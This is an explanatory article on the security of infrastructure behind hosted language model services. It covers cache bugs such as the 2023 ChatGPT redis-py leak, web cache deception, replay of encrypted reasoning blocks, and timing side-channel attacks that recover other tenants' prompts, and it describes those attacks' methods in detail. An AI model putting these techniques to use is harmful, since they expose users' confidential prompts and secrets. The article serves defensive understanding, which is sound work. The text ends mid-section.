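# Security of the back-end infrastructure behind hosted large language model services

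## What surrounds a hosted model and how it can leak

A hosted large language model runs on computers that a company owns or rents. Customers reach it over the internet through a chat page or an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send requests. The company that runs the model and answers the requests is called an inference provider, whether or not it also trained the model. Its customers are called tenants because many of them share the same machines and software. Ordinary web software sits between the tenants and the model, including databases, temporary stores, logs, open-source libraries and outside firms' services. Prompts, account details and access keys pass through all of it, and most publicly known leaks from AI providers began there rather than in the model.

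### The path of one message

Suppose an office worker pastes a lease into a chat service and asks for a summary. The browser encrypts the message before sending it, and the first machine to decrypt it often belongs to a third party. Large services place a content delivery network in front of their own computers. This is a firm with data centres close to most users that accepts connections and forwards them. OpenAI uses Cloudflare for this. For requests to OpenAI's US and European regional addresses, Cloudflare's machines decrypt the traffic inside the chosen region and hold it as plain text while passing it on.

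The worker then logs in. OpenAI's *Sub-processor list* of June 2026, which covers API and business customers, names Okta as the provider of user authentication. After login, the browser attaches a session token, a long random string that stands in for the password, to every request. Programs that use the API attach an API key. Passwords, tokens, API keys and private cryptographic keys are all secrets that grant access to a system, and a thief who copies one gets the same access as its owner. Session tokens usually expire after hours or weeks, while API keys often work until someone revokes them.

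The service now needs the worker's name, plan and settings. These are stored in a database, but a large service gets too many clicks to query the database for each one, so it keeps copies of frequently needed items in a cache, a fast temporary store. The software stores and finds each item by its cache key, a label such as a user's number. A cache of user or session data is called an application cache. OpenAI runs one on the open-source program Redis. *Scaling PostgreSQL to power 800 million ChatGPT users* (Zhang, 2026) describes a caching layer that serves most reads, in front of one primary database and nearly 50 read-only copies. Any program with access to such a cache can read its contents. Items typically stay in the cache for minutes or hours, while the database keeps the permanent copy.

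Providers keep conversations much longer. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company keeps ordinary chats until the user deletes them, then removes them from its systems within 30 days unless it has security or legal reasons to keep them. It may also keep "temporary" chats for up to 30 days. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the same 30-day limit for deleted chats, but its *How long do you store my data?* lists longer periods for some data: up to two years for chats that automated systems flag as breaking the usage policy, up to seven years for the scores those systems assign, and five years for data that users send as feedback. Courts can override these schedules. In The New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI, a court order required the company to keep consumer chats, including deleted ones, until 26 September 2025, according to OpenAI's *How we're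 responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025).

Providers generally encrypt the disks that hold these databases, which helps if someone steals a disk. However, the running service has to decrypt whatever it displays, so an intruder with the service's access can read the data in plain text.

The software first assembles a prompt. The model retains nothing between requests, as Anthropic explains for its programming tool Claude Code, so the software sends the whole conversation again at every turn. Even a five-word follow-up question about the lease is sent with the entire lease. A request router then chooses a machine. At OpenAI, the choice depends on how busy the machines are and on a hash (a short fingerprint) of the prompt's first tokens, which are the words and word fragments that a model reads. The router needs the text only while it routes the request.

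The chosen machine runs a serving engine, the software that loads the model onto the processors and schedules many users' requests on it. Two widely used open-source engines are vLLM and SGLang. The engine's memory contains the prompts being processed, in readable form, and the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. It also contains intermediate results of the computation, which are often kept after the request ends. OpenAI may keep these results in encrypted form on its machines for up to 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the company keeps them for five minutes, or an hour at a higher price, and each reuse restarts that period.

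Engineers create further copies when they log requests to find faults, and analysts do so when they load usage data into their own stores. OpenAI's list includes Snowflake for data warehousing and Confluent for infrastructure management. OpenAI also keeps abuse-monitoring logs for its API, which may contain prompts and answers, for up to 30 days by default. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* commits the company to deleting API inputs and outputs within 30 days, but its *API and data retention* says conversation content is not retained by default, except for its most capable models.

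That exception exists for misuse monitoring. Some attacks show up only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question in the hope that one will work. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* therefore sets a 30-day storage period for these models. Staff cannot read the conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and a tamper-proof log records each access. OpenAI may send samples of flagged content to outside firms. Cinder supplies the moderation platform, which keeps the samples for the length of the review, and TaskUs and Accenture supply moderation services.

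Business customers can ask for zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider promises not to store prompts and answers after processing a request. Even under ZDR, OpenAI keeps images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and ZDR does not cover features that need storage, such as uploaded files. Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that in August and September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a way to monitor for misuse while keeping the stored data in the customer's own cloud account.

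Microsoft, Oracle, Google, Amazon, CoreWeave and Cerebras supply OpenAI with cloud infrastructure, so much of the path just described runs on other companies' machines. Support firms such as Intercom see whatever a customer includes in a support case. If the model calls an outside tool, the tool's operator also receives data and applies its own retention policy.

### The KV cache and prefix caching

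The serving engine holds intermediate results that create risks an ordinary website does not have. For every token in a prompt, the model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. Roughly, the key describes what the token is relevant to, and the value carries its content. When the model works on a later token, it compares that token with all the earlier keys and draws on the values whose keys match best. (These keys are unrelated to API keys or cache keys.) The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the answer grows, so the engine stores them in the KV cache. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) states that the cache makes the work for each new token grow in proportion to the text's length rather than with its square.

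Prefix caching extends the idea from one request to the next. The engine keeps the KV cache after it has sent the answer and reuses it for a later request that begins with the same tokens. The match has to start at the first token, since a token's keys and values depend on everything before it. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* works through a case with blocks of four tokens and a new prompt of 14 tokens, of which the first ten match an earlier prompt. With whole words standing in for tokens, it could look like this:

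| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier prompt | You are a careful | legal assistant answering questions | about the lease below | signed in June |
| New prompt | You are a careful | legal assistant answering questions | about the will below | dated March |
| Engine's work on the new prompt | reuse | reuse | compute | compute |

Ten tokens match, but the engine reuses only eight, because it stores and matches full blocks and the third block differs at its third token. It therefore processes six tokens instead of 14. This shortens the time to first token, the delay between sending a prompt and receiving the first piece of the answer. With prompts of many thousands of tokens, the difference is large enough to measure from outside the service.

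vLLM files each block under a hash that it computes from the block's own tokens and the hash of the block before. The label thus stands for the whole text up to that point. An operator can also mix a "cache salt" into the first hash, an extra value that differs from tenant to tenant. Since every later hash builds on the first, tenants with different salts get different labels throughout and do not reuse each other's blocks.

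The model can answer questions about the lease from the cached numbers without processing the lease again, so the numbers contain the substance of the lease even though they are not text. They need the same protection as the lease itself.

### What there is to protect

Prompts and answers are the largest and most varied asset, since people paste in contracts, medical questions and unpublished code. Account and payment data are the same as at any online shop. Secrets such as passwords and API keys give access to further systems, and customers also put them into prompts, especially when the model works as an agent that logs in to other services. According to Willing, Anthropic cited misuse as its reason for keeping prompts, and some of that misuse involved stolen credentials of enterprise customers. Model weights belong to the provider, not its tenants. Anyone who obtained a copy could run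 the model without paying for it and without the provider being able to monitor its use.

### Why tenants share machines

Giving every tenant separate machines would remove many of the risks, but few tenants could afford it. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes of processor memory and must stay loaded even when no one is using it. To produce one token, the processors read nearly all of those weights from memory, and a single pass through them can serve dozens of requests at once. A tenant alone on the machine pays for every pass and for the idle hours. A very large customer with steady traffic may be able to keep a machine busy on its own, but an individual user cannot.

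Sharing the KV cache between tenants is a separate choice and saves less. Chu and colleagues compared an engine that reused cached prefixes across all users with one that kept a separate cache for each user. Isolation increased the time to first token by 2.3% to 8.9% for a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8.3% to 38.9% for a 70-billion-parameter model. The slowdown depends heavily on the traffic, as the rate of reuse between different users ranged from about 9% to 63% across their three datasets.

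OpenAI does not share prompt caches between organizations, and Microsoft does not share them between Azure subscriptions. Caching within one customer's traffic still saves money. At OpenAI's usual rates, sending the same long prefix ten times costs 2.15 times the price of processing it once without caching, instead of ten times that price. Willison (2026) quotes a member of the Claude Code team who credited prompt caching with making long-running agent products feasible. Shared machines and some prefix caching are therefore close to unavoidable, but a provider can have both without letting one tenant's cache serve another.

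### Four ways to lose confidentiality

Confidentiality means that only people and programs with permission can read information. A service loses confidentiality as soon as an outsider can read the data, even if nobody misuses it. This can happen in four main ways, which differ in who makes the mistake and what an attacker has to do.

A service can leak data without an attacker if its software fetches the wrong record and shows one user another user's data, as ChatGPT did in March 2023. Access controls at login do not prevent this, because the recipient has a valid login and has done nothing unusual.

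An operator can also leave data open to anyone who finds its address, typically by connecting a database or storage folder to the internet without a password. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, exposed a database this way.

An attacker can also use a side channel to infer data that the service never delivers. A side channel leaks information through a by-product of a computation, such as its duration. If the response to a prompt arrives faster than expected, the sender may conclude that the machine has recently processed the same opening words for someone else. Chu and colleagues assume an attacker who has only ordinary accounts and a clock.

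Finally, an attacker can take data through a trusted supplier or with a stolen secret, such as an API key. In a supply-chain attack, the intruder tampers with software that the target installs or breaks into a vendor that already holds the target's data. The compromise of LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects programs to many model providers, was a supply-chain attack. Whether the attacker uses a supplier or a stolen key, the access looks legitimate to the system that grants it.

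Some of these failures come from flaws in widely used software. Such a flaw usually receives a CVE, a public identifier that operators can look up to check whether they run an affected version. A password that one company forgot to set has no CVE, because there is no product for others to patch. CVE counts therefore leave out a good part of these failures.

### Leaks through the model itself

Two well-known kinds of leak are not on this list because they depend on how the model responds to text. A model can memorise passages of its training data and repeat them to a user. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or document, and a model that reads the text follows them, for example by sending private data to an outside address. As a practical test, a leak belongs to the infrastructure if it would persist with a different model on the same servers.

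A leak in the serving engine can look like a fault in the model. If different prompts from two tenants produced the same hash in the prefix cache, the engine would give the second request the keys and values computed from the first tenant's text. The model might then answer the second tenant with details of a lease in the first tenant's prompt. The weights would contain nothing about the lease, even though the answer would look like memorised training data or invention. Retraining the model would therefore not help, and any other model on that engine could fail in the same way. vLLM's developers consider such collisions very unlikely, but they warn that a faster, non-cryptographic hash raises the risk and could leak private information between tenants. Since version 0.11, vLLM has by default used SHA-256, a cryptographic hash with no known collisions.

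## When a cache hands one user's data to another

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of strangers' conversations listed in place of their own. OpenAI took the service offline and published an explanation later that week. The cause was a bug in the open-source library redis-py, not a break-in. OpenAI's Python servers use redis-py to send requests to Redis, their application cache.

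### How the replies slipped by one

Opening a network connection takes time, so redis-py keeps a pool of open connections and shares them among requests. Code that needs cached data borrows a connection, sends its request, reads the reply and returns the connection to the pool. Redis replies to requests in order, without marking which request each reply answers. OpenAI therefore describes each connection as two queues, one for requests and one for replies.

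This works as long as all code that sends a request also reads the reply. But OpenAI's servers use asyncio, a part of Python that lets one program keep many tasks in progress at once, and the program can cancel a task while it waits. This might happen when a user closes a browser tab or a time limit expires. If the task is cancelled after sending a request but before reading the reply, the reply stays unread in the connection.

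With two invented users, Ana and Ben, the sequence could run like this:

1. Ana opens ChatGPT. The server borrows a connection and sends Redis a request for Ana's chat titles.
2. Ana closes the tab at once, and the server cancels the task before reading the reply.
3. redis-py puts the connection back in the pool as if the exchange were complete.
4. The reply with Ana's titles arrives and waits in the connection.
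5. Ben opens ChatGPT. The server happens to borrow the same connection and sends a request for Ben's chat titles.
6. The server reads the first reply in the queue, which holds Ana's titles, and displays them on Ben's page.
7. Ben's titles arrive a moment later and wait for the next request on that connection.

The connection is now one reply behind and stays that way. Three days before the incident, drago-balto (2023) had reported this to the library's developers in *Off by 1*, with a short test. The test stored the word "foo" under the label foo and "bar" under the label bar, then cancelled a request for foo after a millisecond. The next request, for bar, returned "foo". A ping, which Redis answers with "PONG", then failed because the waiting reply was "bar". The request after that, for foo, returned "PONG".

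Most OpenAI users whose request used a connection with a leftover reply saw an error, because server code usually fails when it receives the wrong type of data, such as a number instead of a list. These users had to try again, but they didn't see anyone else's data. The leak occurred only when the leftover reply happened to be the type the next request expected, so the code accepted it. A busy service sends the same few kinds of request all day, so some leftover replies were likely to match.

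The flaw had been in the library for several versions. It became a visible problem at 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, when OpenAI made a server change that unintentionally caused a spike in cancelled Redis requests. OpenAI did not say what the change was. It said a few emails might have gone to the wrong subscribers before that date, but it had not confirmed any such cases.

### What users could see

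The leak mostly exposed chat titles. ChatGPT generates these as short summaries, so a title alone can reveal a medical or legal question. The first message of a new conversation may also have appeared in another user's history if both users were active at about the same time.

OpenAI then found that the same bug could have revealed billing details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active between 1 a.m. and 10 a.m. that Monday. The details were name, email address, payment address, card type, expiry date and the last four digits of the card number. Full card numbers did not leak. The bug sent some subscription confirmation emails, containing the card type and last four digits, to the wrong people, and could make the "Manage my subscription" page display another subscriber's details.

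The 1.2% figure measures possible exposure. Data was disclosed only if another subscriber opened a misdirected email or visited that page during the nine hours, and OpenAI believed that very few people's data had reached anyone else. OpenAI gave no worldwide total, but according to the *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) of the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, it emailed everyone potentially affected, including 440 people in Italy, where ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users at the time.

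OpenAI sent redis-py's developers a patch, tested the fix and strengthened its Redis cluster to reduce connection errors under heavy load. It searched its logs for messages exposed to the wrong user and extended its logging to detect any recurrence. It also added a check that data returned from the cache matches the user who requested it. ChatGPT came back online with all but a few hours of its chat history.

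### Two fixes for one bug

The bug that OpenAI described as patched was only partly fixed for other users of redis-py. Version 4.5.3 protected pipelines, which are batches of commands sent together, but single commands could still leave a reply behind. drago-balto demonstrated this in a second redis-py report, *Canceling async Redis command leaves connection open*. The new test delayed all traffic by a tenth of a second so that the cancellation reliably fell between sending the command and reading the reply.

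The bug therefore has two CVE entries, both reproduced in the bug tracker of Gentoo, a Linux distribution. CVE-2023-28858 covers pipelines and mentions ChatGPT, while CVE-2023-28859 covers other commands. OSV's *PYSEC-2023-46* (2023), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, attributes the second CVE to the incomplete fix for the first. Operators who installed version 4.5.3 after reading about ChatGPT were therefore still exposed. Versions 4.4.4 and 4.5.4 closed the remaining gap, and the release notes in NewReleases' *pypi redis 4.5.4* mark the update as a security release.

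Operators could also have misjudged whether the bug affected them. OpenAI wrote that it appeared only in the asyncio client for Redis Cluster, which spreads a cache over several machines. But drago-balto's tests used the ordinary asyncio client with a single server, and OSV's *CVE-2023-28859* (2023) describes the fixes as addressing leaks across asyncio connections in general.

The first repair fell short partly because of the method the developers chose. drago-balto had proposed closing the connection whenever a request was cancelled, which also discards the leftover reply. The developers instead shielded the exchange from cancellation, so that the library would finish reading the reply even if it was no longer needed. This avoids opening a new connection, but it has to cover every way a program can send a command, and the first version missed single commands. According to the library's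 change log for version 5.0.0, the developers later reverted part of this work and added an option to disconnect after an error.

### The Italian case

Press reports about the leak prompted the Garante to investigate OpenAI, and the investigation soon went far beyond it. On 30 March 2023 the authority temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. On 11 April it suspended the ban, subject to conditions. In November 2024 it fined the company €15 million.

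Only €320,000 of that sum, about 2%, concerned the leak, and the Garante imposed it because OpenAI had not notified it of the breach, not because the cache was faulty. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally requires such notification within 72 hours. The rest was €9 million for failings in transparency, in age checks and in documenting a legal basis for training on personal data, and €5.68 million for not running a public information campaign in the way the Garante had ordered.

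OpenAI replied that it had notified the Irish authority on 23 March 2023, with a breakdown by country, and had expected Ireland to pass the information on. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in the EU can deal with one lead authority for cross-border matters. OpenAI had no such base until it founded its Irish subsidiary on 24 March. The Garante nevertheless rated the severity of this violation as low, citing the small number of users, the ordinary nature of the data, the quick repair and OpenAI's notification to the Irish authority.

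OpenAI challenged the decision before the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the city's court of first instance. The court suspended the fine in March 2025 against a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 it annulled the whole decision because the Irish authority had become OpenAI's lead authority on 15 February 2024, nine months before the Garante decided. The Garante argued that it could still rule on violations already complete by that date. The court disagreed, relying on a European Data Protection Board opinion that a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless a final decision already exists. It added that the Garante's distinction would force a court to examine the substance of a violation just to determine which authority was competent.

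The judge did not rule on OpenAI's other objections. As PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* points out, the court never assessed whether OpenAI should have notified Italy of the breach. Ireland will not necessarily decide that question either, because the Garante had sent it only the matters it considered ongoing, and it treated the failure to notify as a completed violation. The case is therefore a poor guide to what European law requires of a provider whose cache gives one user's data to another.

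### Binding data to its owner

To catch this mix-up, the server has to store the owner's identity in each cached item and compare it with the logged-in user before using the data. If Ana is user 101 and Ben is user 202, the server handling Ben's page would receive titles marked 101, discard them, close the connection and read the database instead. Including the user's number in the cache key, so that Ana's titles and Ben's have different labels, would not have helped. In the trace above, the request for Ben's titles has the right key and Redis finds the right item, but the mix-up happens on the way back. Checking the owner adds a few bytes per item and one comparison. OpenAI's new check on returned data follows the same principle.

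The comparison works only if the server has correctly identified the logged-in user. If a service keeps its login sessions in the same cache, the server may look up Ben's session token, receive Ana's session record and treat Ben as Ana. Every later check then passes, because it compares Ana's data with Ana's identity. To catch this, the service can store a hash of the token in each session record and check it against the token that the browser sent.

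The protection also depends on who counts as the owner of a cached item. An inference provider's tenant is often a company whose own product has thousands of users. A cache that binds items to the tenant prevents one company from receiving another's data, but it could still give one of that company's users another user's data. The provider can bind items to individual users only if the tenant sends an identifier for each person.

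All this assumes that the cache treats each item as belonging to someone and that a request either matches an item or does not. Several caches used with language models break one of these assumptions.

### Web caches that keep a logged-in page

A content delivery network stores copies of files that are the same for every visitor, such as logos and style sheets. It typically identifies them by their web address, regardless of who requests them. In an attack called web cache deception, someone takes the address of a private page, adds a style sheet ending such as ".css", and persuades a logged-in user to open the link. The service ignores the unfamiliar ending and returns the private page. Because of the ending, the network's cache treats the page as a public file and stores it. The attacker then opens the same address and receives the stored copy.

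The security researcher Omer Gil described the attack in 2017, using PayPal as an example. ChatGPT had the same weakness in March 2023. Within days of the Redis incident, the researcher Gal Nagli reported that OpenAI's content delivery network could store a response containing a user's access token. Anyone who obtained that token would have had full access to the user's account. OpenAI fixed the problem after the report.

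The caching network usually cannot identify the logged-in user, so it is difficult to check that a stored response belongs to the person requesting it. The service therefore has to prevent private responses from being stored. It can mark each one "no-store", and the operator must make sure that the network follows this instruction even when an address looks like that of a public file. The operator can also restrict caching to a few named folders and make the service return an error for addresses it does not recognise. More requests then reach the provider's own machines, but caching chat pages would save little anyway because they differ from user to user.

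### Caches that match questions by meaning

Some services save complete answers and reuse them for similar questions instead of running the model again. GPTCache, an open-source program, does this by converting each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and comparing it with the embeddings of earlier questions. If the similarity exceeds a threshold the operator has set, the user gets the stored answer.

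Two tenants may both ask "What is my notice period?" after uploading their leases. The questions are identical, so no similarity threshold can separate them, but the correct answers depend on different leases. If the tenants share a cache, the second to ask receives the terms of the first one's lease. Keeping a separate cache for each owner prevents this, as does sharing only answers that the model produced without private material. The cache key should also reflect everything else that shaped the answer, such as the operator's instructions, the documents and the model version.

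Even with separate caches, a user can receive an answer stored for a different question. "Can my landlord raise the rent during the lease?" and "Can my landlord raise the rent after the lease?" have the same subject and differ by one word, so an embedding may place them very close together. A stricter similarity threshold reduces such errors, but it also rejects harmless paraphrases, which are the reason for having the cache. A second model could check whether a stored answer fits the new question, but this would use up some of the time and money the cache saves. Occasional errors may be tolerable for general questions about a product, but the saving hardly justifies the risk for anything that depends on a user's own records.

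### Predictable cache keys in vLLM

A serving engine's prefix cache needs exact matches, but it compares hashes instead of the texts themselves. Before version 0.7.2, vLLM computed these hashes with Python's built-in hash function, which is fast but offers no protection against someone deliberately looking for two inputs with the same hash (CVE-2025-25183). The hash for the first block of a prompt was computed from Python's empty value, "None", among other inputs. Since Python 3.12, "None" has had the same hash on every machine, so an outsider could calculate vLLM's cache keys in advance.

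The main concern was deliberate collisions. An attacker who can predict the cache keys can search on a private computer for a text whose hash equals that of a commonly used prompt, then send that text to the service. A victim who later sends the common prompt may get an answer based on the attacker's text. Accidental collisions are unlikely. If 64-bit hashes behave like random numbers, the chance of any collision among *n* blocks is roughly *n*² / 2⁶⁵, or about one in 37 million for a million blocks.

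The flaw's official severity rating was low because an attacker must know which prompts others use and find a suitable collision. Version 0.7.2 made the starting value unpredictable. The later move to SHA-256 makes finding a collision impractical, and a separate salt for each tenant ties cached blocks to their owner. An engine could also store each prompt's tokens and compare them directly before reuse, though this would use more memory. Of these measures, only the salt affects a separate leak, in which the speed of a correct match reveals information.

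### Reasoning blocks that worked for anyone

Owner checks also matter for data that the provider does not store. Many models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hide the full text, partly so that competitors cannot train on it, but the model needs it again at the next turn. The providers therefore send the reasoning to the customer as an encrypted block. The customer's program returns the block with the next request, so the provider does not have to store it.

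*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz et al., 2026) found that the three companies accepted these blocks from other sessions and other users, and in many combinations from other models. They appeared to protect all blocks with one global key. A person who had obtained someone else's block did not need to break the encryption. They could include the block in their own request, the provider would decrypt it, and they could often get a weakly protected model to repeat the contents.

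Such blocks were easy to find because developers publish records of their sessions with AI agents. The team collected 6,708 public sessions and recovered text from 315,320 blocks. An AI classifier found private information in 0.3% of the blocks and 4.9% of the sessions. Excluding benchmark runs, which often contain invented people, this information included 62 API keys, 33 passwords and 7 private keys. The team could not compare the recovered text with the originals, but in most test cases its length closely matched the token counts that the providers had billed.

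Even careful users could expose private data. Of 704 private items from genuine sessions, 64 appeared nowhere in the visible conversation. Some users had probably removed them from the text before publishing, but could not see or edit the copy in the encrypted block. Requests to clean up a session repeatedly caused this problem, because the model listed in its hidden reasoning the secrets it was supposed to remove.

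The cryptographer Matthew Green had reported in May 2026 that blocks could be replayed, though in Cryptography Engineering's *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning* he called the vulnerability not particularly exciting. He wrote that the providers did not acknowledge "any security implications arising from side channels or replay ...". But all of them confirmed receipt of the later report by Panfilov and colleagues, who afterwards could no longer carry out the same attacks. That is good evidence of a fix, but it does not show whether the providers now bind blocks to their owners or only stop models from repeating them.

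The paper recommends binding each block to identifiers, such as those of the user and conversation. Authenticated encryption can include these identifiers in the calculation that protects the block from tampering, so the service rejects the block if another account submits it. Alternatively, the provider can keep the reasoning on its own machines and give the customer only a random reference number. This requires storage, and the service must still check who presents the number.

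Providers could link each reasoning block to the user's account or to the exact conversation. An account link would have protected the secrets in published sessions and has few drawbacks, but it would not stop customers from extracting the model's reasoning from their own blocks, which is the providers' commercial worry. A conversation link is stricter, but it interferes with legitimate uses such as editing a chat's history or resuming a session that a colleague has shared. A fix by the providers cannot protect text that someone decoded earlier. Developers who published sessions with these blocks before the fix should delete them and replace every key or password that the agent had access to.

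## What response times reveal about other customers' prompts

When customers share a serving engine's prefix cache, response times can reveal what others have sent, even if every answer goes to the right person. Suppose a law firm sends a confidential draft lease to a hosted model. A rival who has obtained a copy sends the draft's first pages to the same service and times the reply. If the first token arrives unusually early, another customer has probably sent the same pages in the last few minutes or hours. The timing does not identify that customer, but the rival may be able to guess who it was if few people have the draft.

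### How much time a cached opening saves

Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, measured the effect with vLLM and a model of 7 billion weights on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor. For a prompt of 2,119 tokens, the time to first token was 149.6 milliseconds with an empty cache and 32.8 milliseconds when the engine had already stored the prompt. The difference of 116.8 milliseconds comes to about 0.055 milliseconds per token. For a prompt of this length, a straight line between the two measurements gives

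time to first token ≈ 32.8 ms + 0.055 ms × number of uncached tokens

If the first 1,000 tokens match a stored prompt, the engine has to process only the other 1,119, and the reply should start after about 94 milliseconds instead of 150. A sender could notice that difference from another city. Each additional matching token saves only 0.055 milliseconds, much less than the ordinary variation in internet delays.

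Song, Pang and colleagues (2024) calculated a similar figure in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*. A model with 7 billion weights needs about 14 billion arithmetic operations per token, and an A100 performs at most 312 trillion per second, so an uncached token takes at least 0.045 milliseconds. Loading the stored keys and values of a cached token takes about 0.35 microseconds, less than a hundredth of that. For a compressed model with 70 billion weights, the team estimated about 0.45 milliseconds per uncached token, so larger models give an attacker a clearer signal.

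Prompt length also affects processing time, because the model compares each new token with all the tokens before it. *InputSnatch* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2024) models processing time as proportional to *n* × (*n* − *k*), where *n* is the length of the prompt and *k* the number of cached tokens. For a fixed prompt length, the time still falls linearly as the number of cached tokens rises, but each uncached token adds more time in a longer prompt.

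An attacker can sometimes use the number of cached tokens instead of response times. Many providers charge less for cached tokens and report their number with each answer so customers can check their bills. Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) used this number in their tests in *KeyPooling* because network delays do not affect it.

### Confirming a text and guessing one

The rival with the draft lease only wants to confirm that someone has used a known text. Recovering an unknown text is harder. The attacker starts with an opening that the victim probably used, adds one possible next token and times the reply. A fast reply suggests that the guess was right, and the attacker moves on to the next token.

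The number of guesses an attacker needs depends on how many tokens the cache matches at once. Suppose the attacker has to find 16 tokens and can narrow each one down to ten candidates. If the cache matches single tokens, the attacker needs at most 16 × 10 = 160 guesses. If it matches only full blocks of 16, a guess produces no signal until all 16 tokens are right, and there are 10¹⁶ combinations. At 5,000 requests a minute, 160 guesses take about two seconds, while 10¹⁶ take almost four million years.

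SGLang matches single tokens. vLLM matches blocks of 16 by default, and version 0.26 no longer accepts blocks of one token. In 2024, Zheng and colleagues listed blocks of 64 tokens for DeepSeek and 128 for OpenAI. Blocks help the attacker in one way, because a match of 16 tokens saves more time than a match of one and is easier to detect.

Song and colleagues tested small blocks as a defence in SGLang. Raising the minimum match from one token to four weakened their attack but did not stop it. The share of tokens recovered fell from 91.5% to 49%, and the average number of queries per token rose from 215 to 471. Queries increased much less than the number of possible four-token combinations would suggest, probably because the attack used a language model to try likely continuations first.

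Even large blocks offer little protection if the attacker already knows most of the prompt. Addagada gives the example of a banking assistant that sends "Show transactions for account [number] in [month]". An attacker who uses the same assistant can learn this wording and then has to find only the account number. An eight-digit number has at most 10⁸ possible values, and fewer if the attacker knows how the bank assigns account numbers. Checking one particular account in a given month takes a single request, whatever the block size.

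Most commercial services cache a prompt only if it exceeds a minimum length, often 1,024 tokens. A short private question can still be cached, because many applications place long standard instructions in front of the user's words. Sun and colleagues examined 17 publicly available sets of instructions from the programming tools Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode. Each began with 1,559 to 8,794 tokens that an outsider could reproduce exactly. An attacker can therefore copy those tokens to get past the minimum, then start guessing the private text that follows.

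### Three attacks in the laboratory

Between 2024 and early 2025, three teams published attacks that recover text through a shared cache. The third, alongside those of Song and Zheng, was PROMPTPEEK, which Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) presented in *I Know What You Asked*. All three assume an attacker with an ordinary account and no access to the server, and each team ran its main tests on its own machines. The attackers also had useful knowledge in advance:

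| | Wu and colleagues | Song and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test server | SGLang, model with 13 billion weights | SGLang, model with 70 billion weights | vLLM, model with 70 billion weights |
| Target | Users' prompts | An application's hidden instructions | Entries in a medical form |
| Advance knowledge | How the server orders requests; in some tests, part of the prompt | Many similar instructions | The form and many similar patient records |
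| Signal | Order of replies | Time to first token | Time to first token |
| Reported success | 95% to 99% of prompts, at least in part | 89% accuracy in recovering tokens | 62% for diseases, 13.5% for symptoms |

PROMPTPEEK exploits SGLang's scheduling so that the attacker can check guesses by the order of the replies, which is easy to see, instead of measuring tiny delays. When requests have to wait, SGLang by default serves those with the longest match in the cache first. The attacker sends a batch of identical dummy requests, then several guesses, then another batch of the same dummies. The dummy request ends in a very unlikely token and is soon cached. A wrong guess has a match one token shorter than the dummies', so SGLang postpones it until after the second dummy batch. A correct guess matches the victim's prompt in full and comes back before that batch.

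The 95% success rate is for an attacker who knows nothing about the prompt. It rises to 98% if the attacker knows the user's input and wants the surrounding template, and to 99% if the attacker knows the template and wants the input. These rates include partial recoveries. Without prior knowledge, PROMPTPEEK recovered 1,075 of 1,333 prompts in full and another 236 in part. With a known template for fitness advice, 60 requests revealed a user's gender, age, weight and height, while the single token "Frank" in a question about the Frankish Kingdom took 4,093 requests.

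For these cost figures, the team simulated only one user besides the attacker. In a separate test, the attacker recovered less text once there were over 200 other users, because their requests pushed the target out of the processor's memory. Those 200 users together sent less than one request a second. Large commercial services are far busier, but they also have more memory and may move old cache entries to ordinary memory or disks instead of deleting them.

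Song and colleagues targeted the system prompt, the instructions that a developer puts before every conversation and often treats as a trade secret. For each guess, the attacker compared the response time with that of the same text ending in a rare token. With a single comparison, the attacker recognised 88% of cached tokens and mistook 10% of uncached ones for cached. With ten measurements per guess, these figures improved to 99% and 0.3%.

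The full attack reached 89% accuracy and needed an average of 111 queries for each recovered token, but it mostly recovered fragments. Of 200 system prompts, the 100 with the best results yielded an average of 11.6 tokens, and the longest recovered passage had 81. The attacker's language model often failed to guess the next token within the 80 attempts allowed, so better guessing could extend the attack without any improvement in timing. In *OptiLeak*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to improve guesses at difficult specialist terms. They argue that the high query counts in earlier studies understate the risk.

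The medical attack by Zheng and colleagues worked through a form one field at a time, starting with age and gender. To reflect real services, the team limited the attack to five minutes and 5,000 requests a minute. Its timing analysis correctly counted the matching blocks in up to 87% of cases, and was almost always right about whether a whole field matched. The attack succeeded less often on symptoms because patients can describe them in many ways. Even the result for diseases may be optimistic, because the attacker learned likely combinations from the same collection of doctor–patient conversations that supplied half of the test cases. The team also sent its requests through a local interface rather than over the internet.

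Addagada points out that the success rates are not comparable, because recovering free text, choosing among known candidates and filling in a form are different tasks. The results still show that a shared cache can leak exact words under favourable conditions.

Two of the teams also attacked semantic caches, which match questions by meaning. A stored answer arrives within milliseconds, while a new one can take seconds, so the signal is much stronger. The attacker also does not need to find the victim's exact words. Song and colleagues tried to detect whether someone had asked about a particular person with a particular illness. One probe detected 81.4% of such questions and five probes detected 95.4%, with average false alarm rates of about 5%. Zheng and colleagues attacked a simulated legal advice service and succeeded 43% to 100% of the time, depending on the area of law.

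### Does a busy server hide the signal?

The main objection to these results is that a commercial server handles many requests at once, and the requests delay one another by unpredictable amounts that can easily exceed the time a cached token saves.

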